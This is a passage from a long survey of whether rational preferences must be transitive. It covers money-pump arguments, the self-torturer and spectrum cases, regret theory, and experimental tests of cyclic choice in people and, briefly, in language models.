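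The argument assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it strictly prefers either one to a souring of the other. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity. We need transitivity to prove that a souring must break a tie, so someone who thinks that indifference can be intransitive may reject the assumption. For instance, a traveller might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston for $1, but still prefer the free trip to Boston to the one for $1.

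Gustafsson replies that if a dollar doesn't break the traveller's tie, she can be exploited in the same way as someone with a gap. We can offer her the precaution pump with Austin and Boston in place of the egg and the album. This is a good reply if that pump works. If it doesn't, she can protect herself with Thornley's policy, just as Clara can.

The assumption is more plausible for the coffee drinker. Two neighbouring cups taste the same to him, so if one comes with a cent, the cent is the only difference he has reason to care about. A cent would less obviously settle the shopper's choice between four loaves with four litres and two loaves with eight. If it wouldn't, her ranking may have a gap there, and calling her indifferent would be misleading.

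Gustafsson can use a weaker assumption against an agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. He assumes only that improving C doesn't make it worse than A. Suppose the agent owns A, and the exploiter offers, in order, A less a penny, B, C with a small bonus, and plain C. The agent might accept or refuse plain C, so it would take C with the bonus at the third offer. It prefers B to C with the bonus, so it would take B at the second. It prefers A less a penny to B, so it pays the penny at the first. The method doesn't work on the crossing curves, because the shopper has only one strict preference, and improving one of her tied bundles may make it better than both of the others.

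### Bets on a coloured wheel

In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a way to make the shopper's preferences cyclic without assuming that a penny breaks a tie. A wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and each of three gambles gives her a bundle that depends on the color, as follows.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | B | A |
| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | A | C | B |

If the wheel stops on red, the first gamble gives her C and the second gives her B, and she prefers C. On blue and green, she is indifferent between what the two gambles give her. The first gamble is therefore never worse than the second and is sometimes better. Likewise, she prefers the second gamble's outcome to the third's on green, and the third's to the first's on blue, and is indifferent on the other colours in each comparison.

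Gustafsson assumes a *dominance* principle. If one gamble is at least as good as another whatever happens, and strictly better in some event with positive probability, a rational agent strictly prefers it. The shopper should therefore prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The traveller with the trips to Austin and Boston isn't a counterexample to dominance, so Gustafsson doesn't seem to be assuming what he wants to prove.

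But the shopper has a reason to doubt the dominance principle. If the three colours are equally likely, every gamble gives her a one in three chance of each bundle. Someone who cares only about her chances of getting each bundle should be indifferent between the gambles, whichever colour yields which bundle. With a transitive ranking, she could never face this conflict between dominance and caring only about the chances. She could reasonably conclude that dominance is less plausible than it first seems for someone whose ties are intransitive.

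Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepted the dominance principle but raised two problems with applying it. The milder one is that the exploiter doesn't control how likely the shopper thinks each colour is. If she thinks the wheel can't stop on red, she has no reason to prefer the first gamble to the second, and the cycle disappears.

The deeper problem is that preferences may depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a rock climber who is uncertain how fit he will be in a year. He can climb Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) or Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres). If his ability is excellent, all three climbs will bore him, and if it is mediocre, all three will be horrendous, so in both cases he is indifferent between them. If his ability is fair, he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but is indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa.

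Suppose the three events in the gambles are excellent, mediocre and fair ability. The climber has only one strict preference, in one event, so only one gamble is strictly better than another, and no cycle appears. Mongin shows that the argument needs at least three strict preferences across the events. He argues that using a coloured wheel instead wouldn't help, because the climber would still be uncertain about his ability. Each colour would cover three possible levels of ability, with different preferences for each. Mongin concludes that the argument is "by no means invalid" but doesn't apply to every agent.

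This limit is fair but perhaps narrow. If the climber later becomes certain that his ability will be fair, he is uncertain only about the wheel, and Gustafsson can construct the cycle. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation of this kind. The wheel also won't change how the shopper ranks bread and milk, unless she is superstitious about colours.

### Why completeness comes first

Gustafsson defends completeness before the other axioms because his later arguments rely on it. His money pump for completeness assumes none of them. His money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three.

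Gustafsson's argument for transitivity depends on his argument for completeness. Suppose an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't weakly prefer A to C. If it strictly prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference, and he can make the whole cycle strict by adding small charges or using gambles. Otherwise, the agent has a gap between A and C, which he rules out only by arguing that gaps are irrational. So if the precaution pump fails, he hasn't shown that rational preferences must be transitive.

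Some of Gustafsson's arguments against intransitive ties don't assume that preferences are complete. These arguments use charges or gambles to support strong acyclicity, a condition that the coffee drinker and the shopper violate. Bradley thinks rationality requires only this condition. He holds that preferences need not be complete, and therefore need not be transitive either. Petersen notes that an agent's preferences satisfy strong acyclicity exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them and fills in the gaps.

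Strong acyclicity still permits some strange behaviour. Suppose Clara strictly prefers the egg to an antique vase and the vase to the album, but has a gap between the egg and the album. The dealer offers to sell her the egg for a dollar or give her the album. If she takes the album, he will offer to trade it for the vase if she adds a dollar, and then the vase for the egg if she adds another. If both trades are worth a dollar to her, she can predict that she would accept them and end up paying two dollars for the egg, so she buys it for one dollar at the start.

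Without the later offers, she might have taken the album and kept her dollar. She is in effect paying to avoid having more options, which looks irrational. But she hasn't followed a dominated strategy, because she doesn't strictly prefer anything she could have had to the egg minus a dollar.

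## Can intransitive preferences be reasonable?

In most of the best-known examples of cyclic preferences, each comparison looks reasonable on its own, but the example leaves out something the agent cares about or changes the options between comparisons. The hardest examples to answer involve long sequences of small steps. These examples matter even if money pumps work, because an agent with good reasons for its cycle might accept losing money.

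### Two criteria out of three

Suppose Ana is choosing between three flats. She cares about size, light and quiet, and can rank the flats on each from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Flat | Size | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose someone prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of size, light and quiet. If A beats B on size and light, B beats C on size and quiet, and C beats A on light and quiet, her preferences are cyclic. May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) uses an example of this kind. He argued that neither ordinal nor cardinal utility can represent, even approximately, many of the preferences people actually have, which leaves open whether those preferences are reasonable.

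The rule has some appeal because Ana can apply it without deciding how much light makes up for a given amount of noise, and because it works like majority voting. If each column of the table is a voter, two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers, and whose preferences therefore form the same cycle.

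But the rule ignores the sizes of the differences. If flat A is so noisy that Ana couldn't sleep there, a slightly bigger living room and a little more light shouldn't be enough to make her prefer it. If she can say how much each difference matters, she can give each flat a total score, and the totals can't form a cycle. If she can't, the table gives her no reason to put any flat above another, since each is best on one criterion, second on another and worst on the third. She could be indifferent between them or have preferential gaps.

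Majority voting also has a justification that Ana's rule lacks, because voters can claim an equal say in a way that size and quiet can't. The democrat's cycle is harder to dismiss, though it seems to come from treating other people's disagreement as a single point of view.

### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a person whose preference cycle doesn't come from a crude rule. Voorhoeve and Binmore call her Alice in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2005). She wears a machine that gives her a constant electric shock, controlled by a dial with notches from 0 to 1,000. She can experiment with the dial for as long as she likes, and she finds she can't feel any difference between neighbouring notches. Then the dial goes back to 0. Once a week she may turn it up by one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down.

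Alice seems to have a good reason to turn the dial at every notch, because she gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But at notch 1,000 the pain is so bad that she would return all $10 million to get back to notch 0. Unlike the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee, who was indifferent between neighbouring cups, Alice strictly prefers each notch to the one before it, so her preferences are cyclic.

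Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the story is inconsistent. Alice feels no discomfort at notch 0. If each notch felt exactly like the one before, she would feel none at notch 1, and so on up to notch 1,000. The feeling must therefore change somewhere. The change may be only in how often she feels a certain way. For instance, she might feel slight discomfort 18 per cent of the time at notch 10 and 19 per cent of the time at notch 11. She could still fail to notice any difference when she switches between the two.

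In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman criticise an earlier reply of this kind by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, suggesting that Alice may care only about how she feels now, not how often she would describe a notch differently at other times. They also give an example in which nothing is hidden. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives a smoker the same pleasure. She always prefers to smoke the next one, but she thinks a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the disease. The trade-off is the same every time, so it never starts to favour stopping.

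The smoker's preferences still look mistaken if she weighs pleasures and risks by adding them up. The chance of cancer from all the cigarettes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So if the pleasure of all of them doesn't make up for the total risk, the pleasure of one doesn't make up for its own risk. She should therefore refuse the first cigarette, which is a strict conclusion but doesn't seem absurd.

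Tenenbaum and Raffman want to keep Alice's preferences and change the theory of rational choice. They call living without severe pain a *vague project*, because there is no definite point at which she achieves it or fails. On their view, she may turn the dial in any single choice considered alone, but she must stop before the end of the series. This seems to conflict with decision-tree separability. If Alice reaches notch 999, she has the same two options as someone who starts there, yet only Alice would be required to stop.

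In another version of the puzzle, Alice admits that some turns hurt slightly more, but thinks that a slight increase in pain is always worth $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is using a common shortcut. When two options differ slightly in one respect and clearly in another, people often ignore the slight difference and decide by the clear one. Alice ignores the extra pain every time, even though a thousand small increases add up to agony.

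They suggest that she compare each notch with notch 0 instead. Suppose she would need $60,000 to give up a move from notch 0 to notch 11, and would pay $50,000 to avoid a move from notch 0 to notch 749. Then notch 11 is better for her than notch 749. If she values every notch this way, each gets a single number, so the ranking is transitive.

That alone doesn't show that the new ranking is right, since any other way of numbering the notches would do the same. The better argument is that she now has two rankings of the same options, and one of them comes from a shortcut that ignores pain. If she would give back $10 million to undo a thousand turns, then presumably at least one turn did her more than $10,000 worth of harm. Someone who defends her cycle has to deny that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each turn, which is hard to deny for money and pain.

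### From agony to mosquito bites

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed similar sequences in which the steps are easy to notice. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people two questions. Would it be better to have a certain pain, or one slightly less intense that lasts two, three or five times as long? And in a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month, would it be better to have two years of excruciating torture or one more bite every month? He estimates that over 95 per cent of people choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second.

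*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) makes the conflict precise with a sequence of lives. Life A has one year of agony. Each later life, from B to Z, has slightly less intense pain than the one before, but for twice as long. Life Z has about 34 million years of a pain no worse than a hangnail. Most people's answer to the first question implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z. Their answer to the second implies that Z is better than A.

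Rachels and Temkin ask which life is better, not which one somebody prefers. But if life A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, a person who always preferred the better life would have cyclic preferences, and it would be hard to call her irrational.

The argument needs steps of a fixed size. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses Binmore and Voorhoeve's objection that an earlier version was invalid. A simple formula shows how such an argument could fail. Suppose the badness of a pain that lasts at least a year is

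intensity × (2 − 1/years).

For any such pain, we can find a slightly milder and much longer one that is worse. But a pain's badness is always less than twice its intensity. If we start with one year at an intensity of 101 and move to a worse pain at every step, the intensity can never fall to 50. The drops in intensity have to get smaller and smaller, like the steps of Zeno's runner, who always covers half the remaining distance. We can therefore accept both that a slightly milder, longer pain can always be worse and that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, without giving up transitivity.

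Nebel's sequence avoids this problem because it reaches a mild pain in 25 steps. If the intensity falls by 4 at each step, the formula gives the following results.

| Life | Years | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 | 101.0 |
| B | 2 | 97 | 145.5 |
| C | 4 | 93 | 162.8 |
| D | 8 | 89 | 166.9 |
| E | 16 | 85 | 164.7 |
| Z | 33.6 million | 1 | 2.0 |

The first three steps make the life worse, as people expect. The fourth makes it slightly better, because the drop in intensity now matters more than another doubling of the time. Any transitive ranking that puts Z above A must have a step like this somewhere, and the argument is difficult because the step seems wrong wherever we put it. The alternative is to accept that Z is worse than A, and that we perhaps misjudge Z because nobody can really imagine 34 million years of mild pain. Nebel finds it hard to accept that Z is worse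 but doesn't rule it out.

Vagueness may explain why every step looks right even though one of them is wrong. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, invents a relation to illustrate this. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive. Take an ecstatic pleasure and repeatedly make it slightly less intense but twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, but the last is barely noticeable, not ecstatic, so it can't outdo the first. The relation fails at the step where the pleasure stops being ecstatic, but "ecstatic" is too vague for us to say which step that is. "Better" may be vague in a similar way, though Thomas leaves open whether vagueness is the best answer to every such argument.

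Nebel also argues that accepting the cycle has worse consequences than its defenders realise. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the sequence and supposes that this makes A neither good nor bad overall. D has eight years of pain almost as intense as A's, so it is surely bad. Anything worse than something bad is also bad. E is worse than D, so E is bad, and the same reasoning applies to every life down to Z. But in the cycle A is worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

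This argument doesn't assume transitivity. Anyone who accepts the cycle has to deny that things worse than a bad thing are bad, or claim that nothing is good or bad. Someone could still have cyclic preferences over the lives without claiming that each is better than the next, but she would then lose the reason that made her preferences look sensible.

Temkin once claimed that these examples refute transitivity. He now thinks they show that we must give up either transitivity or one of the two popular answers, but he can't decide which. Transitivity seems the last of these to give up. We can partly explain how people could misjudge a small step or an enormous length of time, but not how a bad life could be both worse and better than a neutral one.

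### Regret

Some cycles arise because an option's value depends on what the agent gave up to get it. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed *regret theory*, in which people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. Suppose Ana can choose between three bets on a wheel that is equally likely to stop on red, blue or green.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
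|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £20 | £10 |
| B | £20 | £10 | £30 |
| C | £10 | £30 | £20 |

The numbers have the same pattern as the flats' scores. Ana feels regret when the other bet would have paid more, and she rejoices when it would have paid less. Large differences affect her disproportionately, so a difference of £10 counts as 1 and one of £20 counts as 4.

| Comparison | Red | Blue | Green | Total | She prefers |
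|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | B |
| B against C | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 | C |
| C against A | −4 | +1 | +1 | −2 | A |

She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one for the flats because one big loss now outweighs two small wins, whereas with the flats she counted wins and ignored their size.

In general, if ψ(x, y) measures how Ana feels about getting x when she could have had y, she prefers bet X to bet Y when

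Σ p(s) ψ(x(s), y(s)) > 0,

where p(s) is the probability of result s, and ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). The totals in the table would all be zero if missing £20 were exactly twice as bad as missing £10. More generally, these three bets produce no cycle only if ψ(30, 10) = ψ(30, 20) + ψ(20, 10). If the same holds for all prizes, we can write ψ(x, y) as u(x) − u(y), and Ana simply maximises expected utility. In this version of the theory, then, she can't depart from expected utility without having a cycle somewhere.

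Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, argue that the same is true of a more general form of regret. This result is less secure, because Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, dispute the article's proposition that anyone whose regret-based preferences are transitive and continuous must be indifferent between bets that offer the same chances of the same prizes.

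Ana's three bets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so someone who cares only about those chances has no reason to prefer one bet to another, as with the shopper's gambles on the coloured wheel. Someone who expects to feel awful about missing £20 might have a reason. But then the feeling is part of her outcome, and the amounts of money in the table don't fully describe it.

### How finely should we describe outcomes?

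Broome uses this reply to show that some apparent cycles aren't cycles. Levy retells his example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when the alternative is Rome. If we treat these as two different outcomes, his preferences form a chain:

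home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Here "≻" means "is strictly preferred to", and no outcome appears twice. Ana's cycle disappears in the same way. If the wheel stops on green, bet A pays her £10, while B would have paid £30 and C would have paid £20. Her regret at having turned down B is different from her regret at having turned down C, so A is a different option in the two comparisons.

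But anyone with cyclic preferences could give this reply. Mr S., who had cyclic preferences between three university contracts, could say that being a full professor instead of an assistant professor is a different outcome from being a full professor instead of an associate professor. Any cycle can be removed this way, so if we may always redescribe the outcomes, no set of choices could violate transitivity.

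Broome therefore limits how finely we may describe outcomes. We should treat two outcomes as different exactly when it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. If Mr S. has no reason to care which contract he turned down, his two full professorships are the same outcome, and his preferences are cyclic after all.

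Gustafsson proposes treating outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. If two outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap between them, Broome's rule would count them as the same, because it isn't permissible to prefer either. Gustafsson's rule counts them as different, as they obviously are, because a preferential gap is not indifference.

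However, his rule seems to have trouble with the drinker who can't taste a single extra lump of sugar. If she must be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, even though one and three taste different. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three, while two lumps taste the same as three.

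Gustafsson also considers a version of Maurice who prefers mountaineering even to staying at home when the alternative is Rome. His preferences are then cyclic, but no money pump could make him choose between these two options, because if he can go mountaineering, Rome isn't the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson replies that the alternative matters only because it determines whether staying at home is cowardly. We can therefore redescribe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward, and it is possible to choose between that and mountaineering.

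Under either limit, we can't tell whether Ana's or Maurice's preferences are cyclic until we decide which differences it is reasonable to care about. This is a drawback because ordinal utility was supposed to let economists call a ranking inconsistent without judging what people want. If Ana's regret is painful, she has a good reason to distinguish between the two ways of getting £10. If she wouldn't feel any regret and just dislikes having passed up a bigger prize, Gustafsson would call her cycle irrational. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care about what might have been will disagree, and we can't settle the dispute by appealing to transitivity alone.

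### Choosing without a utility scale

Even if some cycles are reasonable, economists can explain what people buy, as Shafer's theory of demand shows. In 1971 Hugo Sonnenschein had already shown that a shopper with continuous and *convex* preferences has a best affordable bundle even if her preferences aren't transitive. A bundle is best in this sense if she prefers no other affordable bundle to it. Convexity means that if she prefers two bundles to X, she also prefers any mixture of the two to X.

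The proof starts from the assumption that for every bundle she can afford, there is another affordable bundle she prefers. Continuity and convexity let us choose the preferred bundle so that it changes smoothly as the original changes. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that for at least one bundle the two are the same, so she would prefer that bundle to itself, which is impossible.

Shafer's nontransitive consumer has complete, continuous and strictly convex preferences, so she buys exactly one bundle at any given prices and income. In 1974 Andreu Mas-Colell dropped completeness as well as transitivity. He proved that there are still prices at which supply equals demand in every market, if people's strict preferences are continuous and convex and there is always something they would prefer to what they have.

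Part of welfare economics also still holds. At those prices, any bundle that a person prefers to her own costs more than she can afford. No reallocation of the available goods can give everyone a bundle they prefer, because those bundles together would cost more than everyone's combined income.

These results depend on mixtures, so they don't help Ana choose a flat. She can't live in one third of each. But she could choose by lottery, and in 1982 Fishburn published a theory of lotteries that allows for cycles. He kept continuity and replaced transitivity and independence with weaker conditions. If lottery L gives outcome x with probability p(x), and lottery M gives outcome y with probability q(y), the agent prefers L to M exactly when

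Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0.

The function φ takes two outcomes, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). Expected utility is the special case where φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

Suppose φ is 1 for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. If Ana draws one of the three flats at random, her comparison of the draw with flat A is

⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0.

The comparisons with B and C give the same result, so she prefers none of the flats to the draw. The theory therefore gives her a reasonable way to choose even though her preferences are cyclic. But if she draws flat A, she will prefer C, and she has to stick with A.

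Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* also extends their theory to choices between more than two options. It shows that someone who follows the extended theory won't go round a cycle forever or let a trader bankrupt her. This answers the popular version of the money pump, but not the upfront pump, which needs only a single payment.

A single utility scale therefore requires transitive preferences, but not every theory of choice does. Fishburn's theory assigns numbers to pairs of options, so it can represent Ana's preference for flat A over flat B, but it gives flat A no number of its own.

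## Do people and language models choose transitively?

Most people's choices fit transitive rankings fairly well, but a minority seem to choose in cycles when researchers design the options to encourage it. Large language models also give few cyclic answers when they compare ordinary outcomes, and larger models give fewer. Both findings are hard to interpret because people and models often answer the same question differently when asked again. A cycle might come from an intransitive ranking, a mistake, or a transitive ranking that changed between questions.

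### Telling a cycle from a change of mind

The simplest test is to ask about each pair of options once and count the cycles. In a 1954 article, May reported asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
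| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

As with Ana's flats, x beats y on two criteria, y beats z on two, and z beats x on two. Seventeen students' choices formed this cycle, and no student's choices formed the opposite one. The two-out-of-three rule explains the pattern, but mistakes could too. A student who ranks the partners x, y, z and makes a mistake only when comparing x with z gives the same answers.

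The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone is from being transitive. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagined someone who prefers the higher of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. She has one cycle if the exception is that she prefers 0 over 2, but a hundred if she prefers 0 over 101 instead.

Researchers can instead repeat each question many times. If someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, *weak stochastic transitivity* requires her to choose x over z at least half the time. Occasional slips don't matter, because the condition depends only on what she usually chooses.

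Changes of mind can still make choices look intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who keeps offering his supervisor a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the one closer to where she has been teaching. On Mondays the alumni centre (A) is closest, then the library (B), then the coffee shop (C). On Wednesdays the order is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over the term she picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. She violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive every day.

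A different test allows for this. Suppose that an agent draws a transitive ranking at random each time it chooses. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the agent's choice probabilities must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

With up to five options, some mixture of strict rankings can explain the choices if and only if every such inequality holds. The second supervisor in the story passes the first test but fails this one.

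| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 67% | 90% |
| Chooses B over C | 67% | 90% |
| Chooses A over C | 33% | 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Fails | Passes |
| Left side of the triangle inequality | 1.0 (passes) | 1.1 (fails) |

If the second supervisor were choosing by distance, she would have to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, wherever she taught.

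The triangle inequality is not very sensitive when applied to group totals. Of May's 62 students, 39 chose x over y, 57 chose y over z, and 29 chose x over z, so the left side is (39 + 57 − 29)/62, or about 1.08. A student with cyclic answers adds 2 to the numerator and a transitive student adds at most 1. The totals therefore imply only that at least five students gave cyclic answers, although seventeen actually did.

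### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered Harvard undergraduates five gambles to see whether he could produce reliable cycles, not to measure how common cycles are.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

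Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to ignore those small differences and choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but to choose between distant gambles by the chance of winning. He called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. Someone following it compares options on one criterion first, as in dictionary order, but moves on to the next if the difference is below a threshold, like the one in Luce's model of the coffee drinker.

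After a preliminary session with eighteen students, Tversky invited back the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and after each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but he also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he counted five of these results as statistically significant.

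One student explained afterwards that he chose the higher prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The pattern was less common when the gambles were spaced differently. Tversky gave the preliminary test to another 36 students, and 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Six showed it when the chances of winning were further apart, and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

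In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students most likely to choose intransitively, 15 out of 36, and tailored the applicants to each student's apparent threshold. About 31 per cent of the triples he tested were intransitive, compared with an expected 20 per cent under weak stochastic transitivity. When Tversky showed one student the cycles in his choices, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," though he also thought the threshold rule was a reasonable way to choose.

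### Were the cycles real?

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. When they corrected it, only one student's violation was statistically significant. Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's eight students. Six violated at least one inequality, but only one student did so by clearly more than chance would explain. The first student's violation, for example, could be a coincidence. No transitive ranking can put a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and also e over a. At most four of the five can hold, so if he draws a transitive ranking each time, the five percentages can add up to at most 400 in the long run. His add up to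 410, which is close to that limit.

They also repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected in advance. The students chose between updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities on both sets of cash gambles, and no student did on the gambles for other prizes. They found only four significant violations in 107 sets of group data from earlier studies, including May's, about the number expected by chance.

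This reanalysis shows that most of the evidence is compatible with transitive rankings that change, but not that people have such rankings. To choose in Tversky's cycle 80 per cent of the time on all five pairs, a student would have to draw equally often from exactly five rankings, one of which is c, d, e, a, b. It is hard to see why anyone would rank the gambles that way, with the middle one first, one of its neighbours second and the other last. The student who described his threshold rule gave a much simpler explanation. The group data are even weaker evidence of transitive rankings, because totals can hide a minority with cyclic choices, as May's totals do.

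The experiments also forced students to choose, even when they had a tie or a preferential gap. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this builds completeness into every answer, and that near-ties can easily produce majority cycles by accident. They recommend letting people say they are indifferent.

In 2016, *Risky decision making* judged the earlier evidence for cycles inconclusive, because a mixture of transitive preferences, with some mistakes, could also explain it. Later analyses are less favourable to transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications. It also summarises earlier work that applied Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, to the replications. That work found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about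 a quarter of participants. The two methods may have led to different impressions because an ordinary significance test keeps transitivity unless the data are clearly inconsistent with it, while a Bayes factor compares transitivity directly with a model that allows cycles.

Ranyard and colleagues compared two explanations of the cycles. The first is Tversky's suggestion that people ignore differences below a threshold. The second is that people weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize, but a large difference can count disproportionately more than a small one, as in Ana's regret about the bets. The second model fitted significantly better for about a fifth of all participants, and the evidence against transitive models was strong for most of that group.

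Other options may produce more cycles. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes.

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | £2, £4 or £9 |
| B | £1, £6 or £8 |
| C | £3, £5 or £7 |

Lotteries A, B and C each have an expected value of £5. If we draw a prize from each, A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. Someone who always prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed pairs of lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after considering transitive explanations that allow for randomness.

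Together, these studies suggest that some people choose intransitively, but that detecting this usually takes carefully chosen options. We can't tell from them how often cycles occur in everyday decisions.

### Testing purchases

Economists can also look for inconsistencies in what people buy. They usually test for them with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, a slightly weaker version of the condition on chains of purchases that economists had added to Samuelson's by 1950. The axiom allows for ties, so the last purchase in a chain contradicts the first only if, at the time of the last purchase, the first bundle would have cost less than the last. A chain can have just two bundles, as in this example.

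| Trip | Bread | Milk | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1 | £2 | 2 loaves, 5 litres | £12 | £9 |
| Second | £2 | £1 | 5 loaves, 2 litres | £12 | £9 |

On each trip, she could have bought the other trip's bundle and kept £3. If she likes having more of both goods, her choices imply that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other.

The economist Sydney Afriat showed that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function that always increases with more goods would explain all of them. To find one, we need a utility for each bundle, U₁ and U₂, and a positive value for an extra pound on each trip, λ₁ and λ₂, such that

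U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁(9 − 12) and U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂(9 − 12).

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible, so no such function explains her shopping.

Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious a violation is. The index is the largest fraction of a shopper's budgets that we can use without finding a contradiction. If we count only £9 of this shopper's £12 budget on each trip, the other bundle would have cost all of it, so neither purchase shows a strict preference. Her index is therefore 9/12, or 0.75. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

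In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published a large study of this kind with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average index was about 0.88, so most people were fairly but not perfectly consistent. People whose index was one standard deviation higher tended to have 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

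This test provides limited evidence about transitivity because it involves only two goods. With two goods, any list of purchases that fails the test contains two that directly contradict each other, like the shopper's. The experiment therefore could not have found a longer cycle without also finding such a pair, and the Dutch adults' inconsistencies could have come from mistakes or changing tastes.

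In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave similar budget problems to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, covering risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its answers were more consistent than those of human subjects. Its consistency scores barely changed when the researchers varied the randomness of its answers, but fell when they described the same choices differently. These problems also involved two goods at a time, so high scores are only weak evidence of transitivity.

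### Utilities for language models

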